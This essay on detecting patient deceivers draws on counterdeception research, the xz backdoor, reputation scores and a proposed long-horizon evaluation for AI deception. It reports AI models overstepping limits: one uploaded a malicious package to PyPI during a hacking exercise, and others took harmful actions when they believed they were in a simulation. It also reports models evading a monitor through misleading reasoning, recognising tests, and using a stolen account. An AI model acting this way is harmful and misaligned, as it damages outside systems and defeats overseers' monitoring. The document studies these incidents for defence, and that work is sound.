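A long record of honest dealings is good evidence that a partner is not a careless liar, but almost no evidence that it is not a patient one. Suppose that 90 percent of an organization's partners are honest, 9 percent are careless liars who lie in 5 percent of their dealings, and 1 percent are patient deceivers still waiting for a prize worth lying for. Suppose also that the organization discovers every lie and drops the liar.

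| Type of partner | Share at the start | Chance of 100 clean dealings | Share after 100 clean dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Careless liar | 9% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Patient deceiver | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

A careless liar has only a 0.6 percent chance of completing 100 dealings without a lie (0.95 to the power of 100), so almost no careless liars are left and the organization is much safer. But patient deceivers now make up a slightly larger share of its partners than they did at the start, and another 900 clean dealings would not lower that share. To find them, the organization needs evidence that differs between honest partners and patient deceivers while both are still behaving well.

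### What research on counterdeception found

Counterdeception, the work of detecting and defeating an opponent's deceptions, developed mainly as a military subject. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) reports on Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases where someone tried it, although there was some warning every time. The true success rate is probably lower, because historians are less likely to record failed deceptions.

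Whaley also found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. Five were forgeries and five were genuine. The recipients believed all five forgeries and rejected four of the genuine plans, so they judged only one of the ten correctly.

Heuer blames the ordinary habit of fitting new information into what one already believes, especially when it arrives a little at a time. US analysts did this before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, according to an official review. They hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and did not systematically consider the evidence as a whole.

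He doubted that more information or more vigilance would help much. Extra information usually makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate. Vigilant analysts may dismiss reports that conflict with their existing view, and those reports could be the true ones.

Heuer advised listing several explanations, including deception, and asking how well each piece of evidence separates them. Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, add that analysts often forget to ask how likely the same evidence would be if their theory were false. In their example, inspectors detect krypton gas and suspect a uranium enrichment program. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so in a country full of pipelines the gas is weak evidence. Similarly, a useful patch from a new contributor is weak evidence either way, because an honest programmer and a patient attacker would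 both send it.

*Cyber Counterdeception* (2014) notes that experts disagree about whether the deceiver or the investigator has the advantage. Whaley thought the investigator did, but his figures are compatible with either view, because warnings existed and the victims seldom made good use of them.

### Independent checks

An independent check can work because a deceiver rarely controls every source. Stech and Elsässer distinguish a single lying source, such as a spy who invents reports for money, from a coordinated deception, which has to keep many sources consistent over time. R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer in the Second World War, therefore advised examining anything odd through several kinds of source, such as photographs and intercepted signals.

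A check can detect a deception only if it tests the claim the deception depends on. For the Dutch Maoist party, that claim was about who ran it. Confirming a true claim can help the deceiver, as it did when double agents included real units in their reports.

The main burden of checking for a patient deception is maintaining a second source when the first seems good enough. The foreign services that relied on the Trust gradually stopped doing so.

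Even after a check exposes a deception, people may still hold the beliefs it gave them. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received made-up scores. They kept believing they were good or bad at the task even after the researchers told them the scores were fake. An organization that exposes a false source should therefore review the conclusions it drew from that source.

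### Requests that are cheap for an honest body

Another approach is to ask for something that an honest organization can easily provide and a fake one cannot. Jones recommended planned "experiments" of this kind, which force an opponent to reveal more. Asking to attend a lecture at the University of Farmington would have been such a request.

Suppose an honest partner meets the request 95 percent of the time and a patient deceiver 20 percent of the time. If a partner with 100 clean dealings meets it, the chance that the partner is a patient deceiver falls from 1.1 percent to about 0.23 percent, a drop that no number of ordinary dealings could have achieved. If the partner fails, the chance rises to about 15 percent, so the partner is still probably honest and deserves a second test before anyone makes an accusation.

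Poland's demand for the Soviet mobilization plan exposed the Trust, but a genuine underground might also have failed to get the plan. The xz project could have set a requirement that was easier for an honest maintainer to meet. The code that activated the backdoor was only in the release packages that Jia Tan had built. Requiring an outside machine to build every release from the public code would have removed that hiding place and added little work for an honest maintainer.

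Deceivers differ in what they find hard to do. The GPU, the Soviet secret police, could promise to get a man's brother out of Russia because it controlled the border. An AI agent can easily write a detailed plan or answer a message at three in the morning, so neither is a useful test of whether people are behind an organization. A meeting in person is harder for an agent to arrange, but an unwitting employee could attend one, as the staff of the Social Research Center could have done for their Russian managers.

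Announcing a test in advance may deter some deceivers. The University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* describes research suggesting that auditors may prevent fraud without costly extra procedures by signaling how they plan to conduct a strategic audit. A patient deceiver might respond by waiting longer, but the delay would still protect the target for a time.

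### Looking for what never goes wrong

Real work varies, and a forger may get the average right but forget the variation. Jones therefore advised investigators to check whether both the average and the spread of a set of observations are normal. Leo Marks had applied the same idea to SOE's Dutch agents, whose coding was too good for people in hiding.

The method also covers things that should exist but don't. A research institute that has operated for ten years should have former employees, rejected articles and a few disputes over money. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that counting such absences as evidence improved the analysis of possible deception.

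People are bad at noticing what is missing without help. In another experiment that Heuer describes, researchers gave people a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system. Some received a version with parts missing, and even experts failed to properly account for the gaps. Investigators would reduce this problem with little effort if they wrote a list of what an honest organization should have before examining the one in question.

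Looking for an unusually clean record can miss a deceiver who does real work, as Jia Tan did, because someone doing real work also makes real mistakes. A clean record will also become less suspicious as more honest people use AI to check their work. It has to be compared with the records of honest organizations that use similar tools, and those figures may be hard to get.

### Comparing supposedly separate identities

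False identities run by one operator may share the same knowledge, active hours and mistakes, which differ among independent people. They may also have no activity outside the deception, like the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to accept more help with xz. One such account would be unremarkable, but several pushing for the same thing are a reason to look more closely.

Searching a whole community for such links produces many coincidences. A project with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 looks linked by chance, investigators will have about 50 false links to examine. Similar writing is also becoming weaker evidence, because strangers who use the same AI model to polish their messages may sound alike.

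The comparison is more useful when someone is relying on certain accounts being independent. If five unknown accounts support a change, a maintainer can count them as one opinion until some evidence shows that they belong to different people. This takes almost no effort and doesn't require accusing anyone.

### Tracing ownership and money

A long deception usually needs money, and the people who provide it may leave records. OpenAI connected the Social Research Center to its Russian managers through their reports on wages and hiring. But the Swiss police could trace the ownership of Crypto AG only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. An ordinary customer, who couldn't demand documents or question directors, would have learned even less.

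Tracing money can also mislead investigators. If Chinese officials had traced the Dutch Maoist party's funds, they would have found mostly their own payments. In the xz case there was hardly any money to trace, because Jia Tan offered unpaid help to an unpaid maintainer.

Tracing money is therefore most useful for organizations that employ people, rent offices or sell products. Even then, a hidden source of money justifies further questions but does not prove deception, because an honest charity may have donors who want privacy.

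### Reputation scores

*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring open-source contributors on their security record. The design combines seven signals, including how quickly a person fixes security flaws and whether their projects use protections such as code signing. It then adjusts the result for how widely people use those projects, how long the person has been contributing and how many connections they have with other contributors.

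They argue that Jia Tan would have scored badly. The account was less than a year old when it joined xz, had little public history and at first proposed new features for a small set of projects. But that was in October 2021. By the time of the attack, the account was three years old and Jia Tan had been publishing xz releases for almost a year. A score that increases with time and useful work would have risen while the attacker was preparing.

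Kalu and colleagues accept that no reputation system is effective against someone who deliberately builds trust over time, though they note that such attacks take substantial resources. Their proposal also doesn't cover stolen accounts, so it would not have caught the agent that used an established contributor's Fedora account. It includes plans for experiments but no results yet.

One proposal would extend reputation scores to AI agents, with a separate score for each version because agents can change quickly. A new model would then not inherit the trust an older one had earned, and a misaligned agent would have to rebuild trust whenever its developer replaced the model.

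### Reviewing whole trajectories

A reviewer who reads an agent's sessions one at a time can make the mistake Heuer describes in the analysts of 1973. Each session may look harmless even though the full record shows the agent steadily acquiring access it does not need. In LH-Deception, reading the whole trajectory revealed slightly more deception.

Anthropic's analysis of an incident with Claude Mythos 5 gives a clearer example. During a hacking exercise, the model reached the real internet, which it had been told was unavailable. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later stopped the record at many points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding on the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of answers. By the time it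 published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did, so an investigator who asked only then would have missed the change.

Reading the model's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in this incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. In a second incident, with a different model, the monitor raised an alert only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. Reviewers therefore need to judge the actions both with and without the reasoning.

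Long reviews are expensive and expose a great deal of users' private work. A single company may also be unable to conduct them if an operator spreads an agent's work over several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

#### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic has searched its records of past tests for cases where models broke into real systems. The first search began on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything, so waiting for victims to complain would have been unwise.

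That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

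Finding all four is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search that caught half of all such incidents would have a 6 percent chance of catching all four (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, and an unknown incident might look different.

A search for known signs will miss any deception that doesn't produce them. Looking for internet access was a sensible way to find break-ins on the internet, but it would not select an agent that quietly damaged work inside its own company's systems. It would also help little during the building phase of a long con, when there is no break-in to find. Even if the first stage selected every session of a patient deception, a reviewer that judged each session separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it might accept the same bad arguments as the model it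 was reviewing.

After someone discovers a deception, investigators can search the agent's old transcripts again for early signs that nobody knew to look for at the time. This works only if the company has kept the records and can tell which sessions belonged to the same agent.

### The false-alarm problem

Patient deceivers are probably rare, which makes even a good detector's alarms unreliable. Suppose one organization in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fake ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. Among a million organizations, 100 are fake and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 honest ones, so only about 0.9 percent of its alarms are correct.

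For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one in 11,000 honest organizations. Few methods of judging people or organizations are likely to be that accurate.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If investigators apply an equally accurate test to everything the detector flagged, 81 false bodies and about 100 honest ones remain, so 45 percent of the remaining alarms are correct. A third test would raise this to about 99 percent, but the three tests together would miss 27 of the 100 false bodies. If all the tests respond to the same thing, such as a new account with no real name attached, the later ones add much less.

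People who see many false alarms learn to ignore signs of deception. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, experienced auditors read what chief executives had said on calls with investors. They judged fraudulent companies less accurately than honest ones, unless the researchers had told them to look for signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs.

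Audit students did no better than chance even with this advice, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Peecher, one of the researchers, said that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none, then learn not to "cry wolf," and that auditors get quite limited rewards for finding fraud. A company that punishes its reviewers for every false alarm could make them just as reluctant to raise one.

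Heuer, quoted in McPherson's *Deception Recognition* (2010), took the stricter view that analysts should not reject the possibility of deception until a systematic search has found no evidence of it. That is good advice for an intelligence service whose war plan depends on one source, but a software community with 10,000 newcomers would not have the resources to follow it for each of them.

### A possible evaluation

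A test of patient deception would have to give an agent time to earn trust and a reason to wait. For example, an agent could work for a simulated company over 40 separate sessions, connected only by its saved notes and the company's files.

The stakes would grow over time. The agent might draft letters in the first ten sessions, manage suppliers in the next twenty and approve payments in the last ten. One of those last sessions, chosen at random, would contain an opportunity to betray the company for a large gain. Smaller opportunities would appear earlier, which could expose an impatient agent.

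The researchers would compare four groups of agents:

- **Instructed deceivers** have a secret aim and orders to wait for the best moment. They test the auditors.
- **Uninstructed deceivers** have the same aim but no advice about timing. They test whether a model chooses to wait.
- **Deceivers with constant stakes** have the aim, but every opportunity is worth the same. If they strike early while the uninstructed deceivers wait, the growing prize is probably what makes the difference.
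- **Honest controls** have the same tasks, notes and opportunities but no secret aim. They will still make mistakes, which the auditors must learn not to treat as treachery.

After each session, auditors who did not know which group an agent was in would estimate the probability that it was a deceiver. They could also spend a limited budget on the methods described above, such as an independent check or an unexpected request. The agents would have real work to do throughout, so the auditors could not identify deceivers just by noticing which agents were idle.

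The score should depend on when the auditors notice the deception, because an alarm in session 12 could prevent a betrayal that an alarm in session 40 might only help explain. One simple method is to have auditors estimate the probability that the agent is a deceiver after each session, square the difference between that estimate and the truth (1 for a deceiver, 0 for an honest agent), and add up the results as a penalty. An estimate of 0.8 would add 0.04 to the penalty for that session if the agent is a deceiver, and 0.64 if it is honest. Auditors would therefore score better by suspecting deceivers early, but much worse if they suspected everyone.

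The evaluation would need many honest controls. If the auditors flagged none of 300 honest agents, their true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 percent. The researchers would need about 33,000 honest agents to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 11,000. A test of practical size could compare detection methods, but it could not show that any of them was safe to use on a large population.

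It would also leave out some of what makes real deceptions work. Forty sessions might take a few days, so nobody would have come to depend on the agent as Collin depended on Jia Tan. The researchers would also supply the secret aim, and a model that waits when given such an aim may never form one by itself. The result would still be relevant to the risk of people using the model to deceive others.

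### Models that recognize tests

A patient deceiver that suspects a test can simply keep behaving well, so passing only adds to its record of good behavior. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, note that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavior tests. It did so more often in the tests most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those on resisting shutdown.

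Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that had no permitted solution and ran its newer models on them. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, but only when they had expressed a belief that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so the result may overstate how often they would do harm in the real world. Testing a patient deceiver would instead understate how often it would do harm.

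A long evaluation should be harder for a model to recognize as a test, because most sessions in the evaluation described above would contain only ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute found that models recognized its safety scenarios more easily than its simulated workplace. The tempting session might still stand out. To check, researchers could show each session to separate copies of the model and ask whether it looked like a test, without alerting the copy that was taking part.

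Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to let a model continue. Anthropic had only 24 hours for its alignment review before it deployed Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, and the most worrying behavior appeared later. Monitoring a model's real work avoids the problem of artificial scenarios, but researchers no longer know which agents are honest, so they cannot easily measure how much deception they miss.

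### The cost of suspicion

Suspicion can be as wrong as trust, and it harms honest people. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a trick to hide an Egyptian attack, but the offer was genuine. Britain held SOE's escaped agents in Brixton Prison for telling the truth about the Englandspiel.

Heuer warns that deception is an attractive explanation because it makes confusing events look orderly, and almost any evidence can fit it. He thought the CIA had this problem with Yuri Nosenko, an apparent defector from Soviet intelligence. Gaps in Nosenko's story could suggest he was lying, but a careful deceiver could also have told a story without gaps. Treating an absence of problems as suspicious carries the same danger. Investigators should decide in advance what result would clear a suspect, and accept it if it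 comes.

Newcomers to open-source software are especially likely to be wrongly suspected. In 2021, Jia Tan had a new account, little public history and a narrow set of early contributions, as do many students sending their first patch. Kalu and colleagues recommend treating missing information as unknown rather than bad, and responding with extra review instead of rejection. But their formula lowers the scores of new accounts, so a maintainer in a hurry might still treat missing information as bad.

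Some contributors stay anonymous because an employer or a government might punish them. Asking everyone for a legal name would drive some of them away, and a well-funded attacker could still hire someone with genuine documents. Kalu and colleagues also expect a "chilling effect," in which people contribute less because they know a system is scoring them. They suggest limiting such scores to critical projects like the Linux kernel, letting contributors choose whether to share their data, and keeping the scores private.

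Projects can avoid much of this harm by checking everyone who has authority, rather than singling out people who seem suspicious. A project might accept a patch from anyone but require two people to approve every release, including releases by its most trusted maintainer. This would reduce what a patient deceiver gains by waiting, without penalizing newcomers. It would also add work for maintainers, and a project with one exhausted volunteer, as xz had, may not have a second person to ask.
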